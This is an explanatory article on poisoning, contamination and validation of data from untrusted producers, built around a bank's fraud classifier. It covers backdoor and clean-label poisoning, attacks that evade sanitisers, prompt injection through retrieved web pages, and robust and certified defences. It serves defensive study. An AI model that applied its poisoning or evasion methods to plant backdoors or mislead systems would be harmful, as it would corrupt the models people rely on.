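# Consuming data from untrusted producers: poisoning, contamination and validation at the point of use

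## Producers, consumers and the ways supplied data goes wrong

Machine learning builds software from examples. To make a program that recognises fraud, a developer collects past cases instead of writing rules, chooses a model with adjustable numbers (the parameters), and runs a training algorithm that changes those numbers until the model's answers fit the cases. A loss function measures how bad the answers are, and training reduces that loss. The trained model's output on new cases depends on the examples, and very often somebody else made them. A mistake in the data can therefore become a mistake in the software even though no programmer has touched the code.

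A *producer* is whoever creates or supplies data, such as another team, a vendor, a crowd of paid annotators, a website or another model. A *consumer* is the team or program that uses data it did not make. The *point of use* is when and where the consumer's system reads the data and acts on it or trains on it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and with cyber agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, defines data consumers more narrowly, as technical staff who use data they neither produced nor annotated. A program that reads a feed unattended is also using data it did not make, and is usually in a worse position than those staff because nobody is watching.

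Suppose a bank's fraud team retrains a classifier every Monday. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here fraudulent and legitimate card payments. The bank's payments department supplies one row per payment, with amount, currency, merchant, country, time and device, and investigators at an outside vendor label each row. The fraud team receives, say, a million rows a week and produces none of them itself.

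### Error, contamination and attack

*Drift* is a change over time in the form, meaning or distribution of supplied data, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, the payments department might rename a field or start sending amounts in pence, so that a £40 purchase arrives as 4,000, or customers might shop abroad more in December. NSA's examples are a pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres, a type of malware that is new to an anti-virus model, and a merger after which ordinary staff open unfamiliar files and so resemble intruders. Mistakes can also damage data without an attacker, as when an export drops every tenth row or an investigator misreads the rules.

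*Contamination* is the presence in a dataset of records that do not come from the intended source. Suppose the payments department's test system writes invented payments into the live feed, and 20,000 of the million rows are inventions. The contamination rate, written ε, is then 0.02. Each of those rows may be perfectly well formed. The word describes where records came from and leaves open whether anyone meant harm. (Language-model researchers also use it for test questions that leak into training data, which is a separate problem.)

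*Data poisoning* is deliberately supplying data to make a system that learns from it or reads it behave as an attacker wants. Researchers use the term inconsistently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits poisoning to attacks during training. It uses "indirect prompt injection" for text planted for a finished model to read while it works. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers mean only the alteration of training data, while others include attackers who alter the training procedure and hand the victim a finished model. The review reserves "model poisoning" for attacks on the procedure. The fraud team trains its own classifier, so it has to worry about poisoned data.

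The three causes can produce identical rows, so the file alone may not show which one is responsible. Suppose the share of payments labelled "fraud" at a group of electronics shops falls from 3% to 0.5% one Monday. The criminals may have moved on. The vendor may have given those shops to a new investigator, or merged in labels from another client with a looser definition of fraud. Or somebody at the vendor may be taking bribes to label fraudulent payments as legitimate.

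NSA's rule of thumb, that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attack, is weak in both directions. A switch from miles to kilometres, which NSA itself lists under drift, happens overnight. Attackers can also be patient. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on the detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining teaches the detector that such readings are normal, and a real attack later goes unnoticed.

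Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that the volume and variety of modern training data make it impractical to read every record by hand. The fraud team can still hold back a suspicious batch without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. If told about the problem, an honest producer will repair the feed, while an attacker will learn which test to avoid.

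### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. An attacker's goal may be to make a system useless (availability), to make it produce outputs the attacker chose (integrity) or to extract what it should keep secret (privacy). For generative models they add misuse, which means getting past the owner's restrictions. Poisoning in a case like the bank's serves the first two goals and takes three forms.

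An attacker may try to make a model less accurate on all its inputs. In an early demonstration from 2008, Nelson and colleagues generated spam containing long sequences of words that occur in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it mistook more legitimate mail for spam. A similar attack on the bank's classifier would make it decline so many honest purchases that the bank switches it off. The team can usually detect such damage by measuring accuracy on records the attacker has not touched.

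A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases, for example so that it always clears one account that launders money. Overall accuracy barely changes, and Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Fendley and colleagues judge such an attack by its success rate on triggered inputs and by the model's performance on clean ones, which should stay close to normal to avoid suspicion. Testing the model only on clean inputs therefore does not reveal the backdoor.

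According to Vassilev and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues found that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and a photograph of someone in sunglasses carries no sign of being poison. Defenders therefore have to assume something about the attack, such as that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, and an attacker can try to break that assumption.

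An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the model's design and the settings, to black-box, where they can at most send inputs and see the answers. Grey-box covers everything in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers study it because it shows how well a defence holds up in the worst case. An attacker who knows less can still build a stand-in model, craft poison against it, and rely on the poison to work on the real one as well. Supplying wrong labels takes hardly any knowledge, although an attacker who wants to cause general damage that way may need to control a large share of the data.

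Capability covers which fields the attacker can write, in how many records, and for how long. In the bank, all three depend on the attacker's position.

| Attacker | Fields under control | Knowledge | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | Amount, merchant and time of the fraudster's own payments; no labels | Whether each payment goes through | Until the bank closes the accounts |
| Corrupt investigator at the vendor | Labels on assigned cases | The labelling rules | Until someone audits the work |
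| Insider in the payments department | Every field except the labels | Field definitions, perhaps the training code | As long as the job lasts |
| Intruder in the shared folder | Everything in the files | Whatever the files reveal | The time between delivery and training |

The fraudster looks weakest but is well placed to carry out a backdoor attack, which requires planting examples in the training data and presenting the trigger later. A customer can do both by making payments. However, the fraudster doesn't control the labels, and poisoning under that restriction is called *clean-label*. It typically takes more records than an attack with false labels, but Vassilev and colleagues consider it the more realistic threat. Malware classifiers face it routinely because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, while anti-virus signatures or other outside methods decide the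 label.

The amount of poison in a dataset can be measured in two ways. The contamination rate ε is the share of records that are poisoned, provided nothing else contaminates the data, and the *poison count* is the number of poisoned records. A hundred poisoned rows are 0.01% of a million rows but 0.001% of ten million. Adding clean data lowers the rate but not the count, so it dilutes an attack only if the attack's success depends on the rate. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model, whatever its size.

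Duration matters because many systems keep learning, and an attacker gets another chance each time they do. If a classifier is retrained weekly, that is 52 chances a year. In federated learning, where many participants send updates to train a shared model, most backdoors fade once the attacker's machines stop taking part regularly. The documented real cases all exploited continuous updating. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its users and lasted less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, and classifiers that learned from them misidentified the family.

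### Where outside data enters

The fraud classifier takes in outside training data once a week. A large language model takes in outside data at more points and uses it for a different purpose at each.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text corpus. Nobody labels the data, because the text already contains the right answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to use computing power most efficiently. No developer writes that much text in-house, so developers scrape the web.

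*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people compare answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer. These datasets are far smaller than pretraining data and more carefully chosen, but they often come from many people, any of whom could be careless or hostile. A few bad records also make up a larger share of a small dataset.

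*Retrieval* happens after training, at run time. For each question, the system searches a collection of documents or the web and places what it finds in the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. Every question is therefore a point of use. Suppose the bank gives its investigators an assistant that reads merchants' websites and drafts case notes. A merchant who edits a page changes what the assistant reads that same afternoon, without any training run. Worse, a language model receives data and instructions through a single channel, so a sentence on the page can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, the decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

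### Content, origin and limits

Consumers protect themselves by testing what the data contains, establishing where it came from, and limiting what it can do. Each approach fails on cases that another handles.

*Validation of content* checks the records themselves. It usually begins with a *schema*, which lists the fields, their types and their permitted values. For example, an amount must be a positive number, a currency must come from a fixed list, and a label must be "fraud" or "legitimate". Statistical tests add comparisons, such as this week's median amount against last month's. The schema catches the renamed field and the comparison catches the switch to pence, but a row designed to look ordinary passes both.

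*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who changed it and how. If every row carried the identifier of the system that wrote it, the 20,000 invented payments would stand out immediately, however plausible their contents. NSA recommends a signed, append-only log of changes so that no single party can rewrite the history unnoticed. But data with a flawless provenance can still be false, as the corrupt investigator's labels are, and NSA acknowledges this in its text on signed media metadata.

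There are two kinds of *limits*. A *bounds check* tests that a value, size or count is within a set range before the system uses it. For example, it might stop Monday's run if a file has three times the usual number of rows. Limits on influence restrict how far any one record or producer can move the model, even after passing every test. The fraud team might cap the weight of each investigator's labels, or divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so that a handful of bad rows can corrupt only a few votes. Vassilev and colleagues list such partitioning among the defences that come with a mathematical guarantee. Limits are useful to consumers because they work the same way against mistakes and attacks. However, they also restrict honest but unusual data, including the first few rows that show a new kind of fraud.

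### Data that changes after the test

All of this assumes that the model receives the same data the team tested. Engineers confirm this with a *hash*, a short, fixed-length string that a public algorithm computes from a file. NIST explains that with the algorithms in its hash standard, any change to the input will very probably change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two different inputs with the same hash. An *integrity check* compares a fresh hash with one recorded earlier. If they match, the data is bit for bit the same. The check does not show whether the data was good when the first hash was recorded, and a new weekly feed has no earlier hash unless the producer supplies one.

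Without such a comparison, data can change unnoticed between test and use. Suppose that at 06:00 the fraud team's program runs every test on the vendor's label file in a shared folder and logs a pass. At 06:20 the vendor's server uploads a corrected version under the same name. At 06:30 the training job opens the file by name and reads untested labels. An intruder could also have replaced the file during that half hour.

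Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *CWE-367*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, defines it as checking a resource whose state can change before use in a way that invalidates the check. MITRE's standard example is a program with administrator rights that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens it, using the file name both times. Between the two steps, the user can replace the file with a link to another, so the program opens a file the user had no right to alter. In one recorded case, attackers could install an untrusted browser add-on by replacing the file after the browser had verified it.

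Shortening the interval between check and use makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the flaw. MITRE advises locking the resource before the check. For the fraud team, that means copying the vendor's file into storage that only the team can write to, recording the copy's hash, and running the tests on the copy. The training job then recomputes the hash on the bytes it has loaded and stops if the two differ. For stored datasets, NSA similarly recommends verifying the database's certificate when a training run opens it and aborting the run if verification fails.

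A dataset supplied as a list of web addresses is harder to check, because the content sits on other people's servers and a stranger can buy an expired domain. The assistant that reads merchants' pages has no fixed copy to test in advance, so its tests have to run on the text it has just fetched, before that text reaches the model.

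## Limiting the influence of bad records, from 1960

Some calculations limit how far a bad record can move the result, even if the record has passed every test. Statisticians began to study them around 1960, when they were worried about faulty instruments and mixed-up samples. People who defend machine-learning systems adopted much of the theory half a century later.

### Contaminated distributions

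In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey published a survey of what happens when data comes from a "contaminated" distribution. Statisticians usually assumed that measurement errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and chose the methods that work best under it. Tukey's best-known example compares two measures of spread. The mean deviation is the average distance of the readings from their average, and the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance. On exactly normal data, the standard deviation gives a more precise answer from the same number of readings. But contaminating the data by as little as 0.8% removes this advantage, as Stigler (2010), a historian of statistics, points out. Because the standard deviation squares the distances, a few wild readings can dominate it. A reading 10 units from the average adds 10 to the sum of distances but 100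 to the sum of squares.

Hardly anyone would notice 0.8% on a graph, which bothered Tukey. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey reasoned that people detect gross departures from the bell curve, so the practical danger comes from those they can barely detect or can't detect at all.

Peter Huber, who took up the problem in 1961, gave it the form that researchers still use. Call the distribution of honest data P and let Q be any other distribution. The consumer receives data from the mixture

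(1 − ε)P + εQ

so each record comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. The consumer does not know Q and cannot see which records came from it. When the bank's test system writes invented payments into the live feed, P describes the real payments, Q describes the inventions, and ε is 0.02.

Huber's model suits accidents. An adversary in this model chooses Q without looking at the honest records and can only add to them. Security researchers usually prefer a stronger version, the *strong contamination model*. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as one in which the adversary inspects n honest records and replaces up to εn of them with anything. The outside fraudster at the bank, who can make payments but cannot delete anyone else's, is closer to Huber's version, while the intruder in the shared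 folder is a strong adversary.

### One hundred readings

Suppose a hostile supplier wrote 5 of 100 sensor readings, and the 95 honest ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each hostile reading is 100, the mean of the whole set is 5 × 100 / 100 = 5, far above nearly all the honest readings. Five readings of a million would move the mean to 50,000, and even a single hostile reading could move it any distance. Statisticians call the fraction of the data that an adversary must control to move an estimate arbitrarily far the estimate's *breakdown point*, and for the mean it is effectively zero.

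The simplest fix is clipping, which replaces every reading above 3 with 3 and every reading below −3 with −3. About three genuine readings in a thousand lie outside those limits, so clipping hardly changes genuine data. After clipping, the attacker's five readings out of 100 count as 3 each and move the mean by 5 × 3 / 100 = 0.15. Whatever values the attacker sends, a cap of c limits the shift to about ε × c, where ε is the attacker's share of the readings.

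Clipping at 3 works only because the centre and spread of the honest readings were known beforehand. A team that calculated them from all 100 readings would get a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 22. Limits set three standard deviations from that mean would clip the hostile readings to about 70, and the mean would still be 3.5. The limits have to come from data the attacker has not touched, or from a calculation that resists the attack.

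The median, the middle reading after sorting, is such a calculation, and its breakdown point is one half. With five hostile readings at the top of 100, the median has 50 of the 95 honest readings, or 52.6%, below it, which puts it at 0.066 on the bell curve. Hostile readings of 4 have the same effect as hostile readings of 4 million. A strong adversary can do somewhat better by starting from 100 honest readings, deleting the five lowest and adding five high ones. The median then has 55% of the original readings below it, which puts it at about 0.126.

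No method can guarantee an error below 0.066 in Huber's version. Suppose the true mean is either −0.066 or +0.066. With 5% contamination, each case has a contaminating distribution Q that makes the two mixtures identical, so even unlimited data would not show which mean is the true one. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases. Diakonikolas and Kane use the same argument to show that every estimator has an error of at least the order of ε. Sampling error shrinks as data accumulates, but buying more rows from the same partly corrupt feed does not reduce this error.

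On clean, normally distributed data, the median is a noticeably less precise estimate of the centre than the mean. Huber's own estimator combines the two approaches. It squares small deviations, as the mean does, and counts large ones only in proportion to their size, as the median does, which caps the influence of any one reading. The point where it switches depends on ε.

Huber recalls that Tukey advised working analysts to run both the classical and the robust method routinely, and to think hard only when the results differ enough to matter. The bank's fraud team can do this with almost no extra effort. Huber also considers it as foolish to always insist on a breakdown point near 50% as to settle without thought for one below 5%.

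### Why many dimensions are harder

A payment has perhaps ten fields, but an image, or the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a sentence, can have thousands. Each field is a dimension. Taking the median of every field separately becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. Each median can be off by up to 0.066, and the errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the estimated centre can be 0.066 × √d from the true one in d dimensions. That is 0.66 in 100 dimensions and 6.6 in 10,000. At a distance of 6.6, a bell-shaped cloud of data centred on the estimate would hardly overlap the real one.

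Throwing away distant records doesn't help much when each record has many fields. With 10,000 fields, an honest record typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, because small deviations in every field add up. An attacker can place 5% of the records at distance 100, all in the same direction. These records are no further out than typical honest ones, but together they move the mean by 5.

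Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median, a point that is acceptable when the data are viewed from every direction. Its error stays of order ε for normal data, but there are infinitely many directions, and computing it exactly is infeasible in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that checks finitely many directions and takes time that grows like 2^d. For several decades, statisticians had to choose between fast methods and robust ones.

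### The filtering algorithms of 2016

In 2016, Lai, Rao and Vempala found a fast method for estimating the mean, with error that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the dimension. The same year, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues removed the dependence on dimension altogether in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. They recognized that a consumer does not need to find every bad record, because those scattered in random directions largely cancel out. Bad records move the mean far only if many of them pull it in the same direction, which leaves a detectable pattern.

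The size of the trace follows from a short calculation. If a fraction ε of the records moves the mean by δ in some direction, those records must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction. They then add about ε × (δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance there (the variance is the standard deviation squared). When 5% of the records move the mean by 1, they lie about 20 away and add about 20 to a variance that should be 1. The attack above, which moved the mean by 5, adds nearly 500. The filter searches for that excess:

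1. Compute the mean of the records and their covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of fields varies together.
2. Find the direction in which the data varies most. Mathematically, this is the top eigenvector of the matrix, and computers find it quickly.
3. Compare the variance in that direction with what honest data should show. If it is not much larger, stop and return the mean, because any bad records still present cannot have moved it far.
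4. Otherwise, reduce each record to a single number, its position along that direction. Find a distance from the centre beyond which there are many more records than honest data would put there, and delete those records.
5. Start again with the records that are left.

Step 4 inevitably also deletes some honest records. The algorithm chooses the cut so that at least two thirds of the deleted records are bad, which makes the set cleaner each time and limits the total number of honest records lost. Against the strong adversary, and for data with tails no heavier than the bell curve's, the final error is of the order of ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.05, this is about 0.09 times a constant.

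The method requires the consumer to know roughly how much honest data varies, because step 3 compares against that. If the consumer knows only an upper limit σ on the standard deviation in any direction, the error rises to the order of σ√ε, or about 0.22σ in the example, and no method can do substantially better. The method also needs on the order of d/ε² records, which is 4 million for 10,000 dimensions and 5% contamination. Fast methods typically work only when the bad fraction ε is well below one half, according to *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024).

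*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios, because its thresholds were too cautious. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues therefore tuned the threshold until the filter discarded between half and one and a half times the suspected share of bad records, so the user has to supply a guess at that share, ε. In tests with 10% noise and 100 to 400 dimensions, the tuned filter was almost as accurate as the plain mean of the honest records alone. The errors of the ordinary mean, of deleting distant points and of two other standard methods all grew with the dimension.

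They also tried it on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had shown that a two-dimensional summary of such data resembles a map of Europe. Adding a small amount of noise destroyed the map, and the filter restored most of it, but it also removed some genuine records, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, and a group that small looks just like contamination. A bank that filtered its payments this way could easily discard those of customers from a country where it has few account holders.

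### Attackers who know the rule

Estimating a mean is the simplest kind of learning. A classifier learns a boundary between classes, and an attacker trying to move it may be able to choose labels as well as positions. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. Their emails contained a large share of the dictionary, so training on them slightly raised the spam score of nearly every word. Controlling only 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. In a narrower attack, the emails contained only words the attacker expected in one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid, and the filter then blocked that message.

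One of their defences measured a suspect message's influence directly by training the filter with and without it. The defence rejected the message if including it made the filter worse at classifying mail whose labels were known. This caught the dictionary emails but missed the narrow attack, which affected only how the filter classified a message that had not yet arrived.

Many teams preferred to sanitise their data, which means deleting outliers before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang asked in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) how much damage an attacker can still do afterwards. In their set-up the consumer finds the centre of each class, deletes every record too far from the centre of its own class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. (A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.) An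 attacker who knows the rule will submit only records that it permits. For any choice of weights, the training loss is then at most

loss on the honest records + ε × (largest loss that any permitted record could cause)

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, so the lowest value this sum can take is an upper limit on the damage from any permitted attack, including attacks nobody has thought of. The reasoning is the same as for clipped readings, with the largest permitted loss in place of the cap of 3.

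The ceiling on the damage depends on the data. For handwritten 1s and 7s, and for photographs of dogs and fish, it was low enough that even the best possible attack would do little harm. For film reviews from the website IMDB, 3% poisoned records raised the test error from 12% to 23%. That classifier had a separate feature for each word, and a limit on distance leaves an attacker plenty of room in tens of thousands of dimensions.

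*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) points out that the guarantee concerns average accuracy, does not protect any particular input, and holds only if the test data comes from the same distribution as the honest training data. The guarantee is also weaker if the consumer computes the class centres from the poisoned data. The attacker can then shift the centres, much as the five readings of 100 shifted the limits for clipping, and the rule will let in worse records.

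In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang went on to attack the sanitisers people were using. These included detectors that flag records far from their nearest neighbours, records on which the model has an unusually high loss, and records that fit poorly with the main patterns in the data. All of them look for outliers. The attacks therefore placed the poisoned records close to one another, so that each had near neighbours, and searched only among records that would pass the detector. With 3% poison, they raised the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that ignored the sanitisers failed against them. Stopping older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a sanitiser will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

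### Spectral signatures of backdoors

Deep neural networks gave attackers a further advantage because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they have enough capacity to memorise poisoned records without getting noticeably worse on ordinary ones. In a simple model, poison that teaches something false competes with the honest data, but a large network can learn both, which is why an image classifier with a backdoor still scores well on clean test images.

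To respond to a trigger, a network must learn to recognise it, so the trigger should show up in the network's *representation* of an image, the list of numbers in one of its last layers before it picks a class. Tran, Li and Madry tested this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They trained a network on poisoned data and collected the representations of all images with the same label. In each class they found the direction of greatest variation, as the 2016 filter does, and scored every image by how far it lay along that direction. They deleted the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned ones, and trained a new network on the rest. This largely removed the backdoor in their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The raw pixels would not have been enough, because a small patch barely changes an image.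 The patch is easier to detect in the representation because training amplifies whatever helps to predict the label.

The variance calculation also shows when the method will fail. If the average representations of poisoned and honest images in a class are a distance Δ apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. The poison stands out only if this exceeds the natural variance of the honest images in their most variable direction. If that natural variance is 1, 5% poison needs a gap of about 4.6, while 0.1% poison needs a gap of nearly 32. The signature weakens as the poisoning rate falls, and an attack on a language model can succeed at a very low rate, since 250 documents may be enough. An attacker can also change the gap. Zhao and colleagues describe "feature collision" attacks, which alter correctly labelled images until their representations match those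 of a chosen target. Spectral and clustering filters have also missed poison in training data written by another model.

### When a planted pattern looks natural

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) showed that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without further assumptions, so a better detector would not solve the problem. Suppose many of the cats in a collection of pet photographs happen to sit on a red cushion. A classifier trained on the collection learns that a red cushion suggests a cat, and may call a dog on a red cushion a cat. Now suppose an attacker planted those photographs, all of them real cats with the correct label, in order to use the cushion as a trigger later. The two datasets can be identical, byte for byte. A detection program that receives only the dataset must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

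Khaddaj and colleagues reviewed existing defences and found that each relied on an assumption, often unstated. They explicitly assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measured a feature's strength by how much the model's answers change when more examples with that feature are added to the training set, and developed a detector with a theoretical guarantee if their assumption holds.

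A careful team would want to remove the cushion pattern whether or not an attacker planted it. But the same test would also pick out patterns that the classifier needs, such as whiskers, and somebody who knows about cats has to tell the two apart. In fraud data, nobody may be able to tell. A merchant code that goes with honest payments 99.9% of the time could belong to a well-run shop or be a planted trigger.

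The common assumptions, and the ways in which they fail, are these:

| Assumption | What it allows | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned representations lie far from honest ones in the same class | Deleting records that stand out in the direction of greatest variation | The poison rate is low, or the attacker keeps the representations close |
| The backdoor is the strongest feature | Deleting the group of records with the greatest joint effect on the model | A natural feature is stronger, or the attacker settles for a weak trigger |
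| The consumer has a small set of clean records | Testing or repairing the finished model | The clean set came from the same producer |
| The poison count is below a known number | Voting among models trained on separate data | The attacker supplies more records than that |

Most defences that work on a finished model depend on the third of these, the clean set, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). These defences use it to detect poisoned models, recognise inputs that carry a trigger, or train away the bad behaviour.

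### Voting among models

The last assumption in the table concerns only the number of bad records, and it is the only one that assumes nothing about what they look like. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) explains why this is useful. How well a reported attack works depends heavily on how researchers set up the test, and somebody may later devise an attack that adapts to the defence. A proof that covers every possible set of bad records, up to a stated number, avoids both problems.

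Levine and Feizi obtained such a proof for deep networks with the partitioning defence. A hash function assigns each training record to one of k parts, a separate model is trained on each part, and the answer with the most votes from the k models wins.

The hash must depend only on the record's own contents, so that inserting or deleting one record changes exactly one part and therefore at most one model. If a program instead assigned records to the parts in turn, one inserted record would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so the researchers sort the records within each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

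Suppose 1,000 models classify a payment, with 640 votes for "legitimate", 300 for "fraud" and 60 for "refer to a human". An attacker wants "fraud" to win. One poisoned record can at most switch one model's vote from "legitimate" to "fraud", which narrows the gap of 340 by two. After 170 such switches the vote is tied at 470 each. The answer therefore survives any 169 insertions, or 170 if ties go to "legitimate". With that tie rule, the certified number is half the gap between the top two answers, rounded down, so it can never exceed k/2 for k models.

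Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the altered record may hash to a different part, removing a record from one model's training data and adding one to another's. The vote above therefore tolerates about 85 altered records. The proof also works in reverse, so the fraud team does not have to start from clean data. If its data differs from the clean version by at most 169 insertions or deletions, models trained on the clean version would have given the same answer.

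A certificate applies to one input at a time. An attacker with 200 poisoned records cannot change the answer above but may be able to change the answer on a payment where the vote was closer. A certificate shows only that the poison did not cause the answer, which may still be wrong.

### What the votes cost

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than a single model trained on everything. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs (39,209 images). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified answer.

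| Dataset | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the vote works with only 20 examples per model. With 3,000 models, each was right only about half the time, but their errors differed and the vote was still right 93% of the time. On the harder photographs, adding models made the certificates smaller, because the individual models became too weak to agree. The best result there, nine changes in 50,000 records, is less than 0.02% of the data. That would protect against a few bad entries from a careless annotator, but not much more.

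Training takes less computing than prediction. Each model is trained on little data, so the 50 models for CIFAR-10 together took about 75 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 models for the digits took about 13 and a half hours. Teams can also train the models in parallel. But every prediction needs k models instead of one, for as long as the system is in use.

Results are better if the attacker can change only labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all the images without their labels, and divide only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89%, and half of the images had certificates against at least 392 false labels, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. This approach suits the bank if it trusts its payments department but worries about the outside vendor, which supplies only labels.

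If the fraud team hashes whole rows, one corrupt investigator who labels 5,000 of them will reach practically every model, and the certificate will be worthless. If it hashes the investigator's identifier instead, all of that person's labels will go to one model and change at most one vote, however many are false. This works only if the identifiers are genuine, so part of the problem becomes verifying who supplied the data. The parts would also be uneven, and each model would reflect the habits of a few investigators.

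*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) summarises a variant by Jia and colleagues, who train each model on a random subsample and take the same kind of vote. A single record can then affect several models, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Certificates for language models

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, but a language model writes one token after another, and each token affects the next. If an attacker changes the third token, the votes on the fourth no longer refer to the same sentence. The number of possible answers also grows exponentially with length. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the voting method to generated text by distinguishing two properties. An output is *stable* if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is *valid* if no such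 attack can make the model produce a particular harmful output. Stability is often stricter than necessary, because an attack that makes cleaning advice begin with "To" instead of "You" does no harm, unlike one that makes the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

Validity is usually easier to certify, because a harmful answer tends to start with few votes. Suppose the attacker wants the answer with 60 of the 1,000 votes above to win. The attack that needs the fewest switches takes votes from the leader. After 290 switches, the leader and the target are tied at 350, and the other answer still has 300. The attacker therefore needs about 290 poisoned records, compared with about 170 to make the runner-up win. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm does this calculation for any distribution of votes.

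Their largest test concerned tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100, fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, on each part, and combined the copies' outputs by vote. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble issue a different valid call. The maximum with 500 models is 250, so the votes were close to unanimous. The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

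Running all 500 models in turn on one processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. With enough processors running in parallel, it falls back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers up to six times faster, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Longer text is harder to certify. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, basic voting could certify that one poisoned record would not change the first token in 86% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. For nine poisoned records, the figure was 10% to 46%. The certified stretch of text was about six tokens for one poisoned record and half a token or less for nine.

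Certificates describe the worst case, and real attacks may do less damage. Ghitu and Wicker also ran an existing attack that poisons 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as the car maker Tesla. Poison on that scale reaches all 20 parts, so the certificate gives no guarantee. Even so, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 49% for a single OLMo model to 6%.

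These certificates cover only the data that the team divided up. The 500 tool-calling models are copies of the same pretrained model, which its developers trained on one large corpus. A backdoor in that corpus could reach all 500 voters.

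## Silent drift and data tests in production pipelines, from 2014
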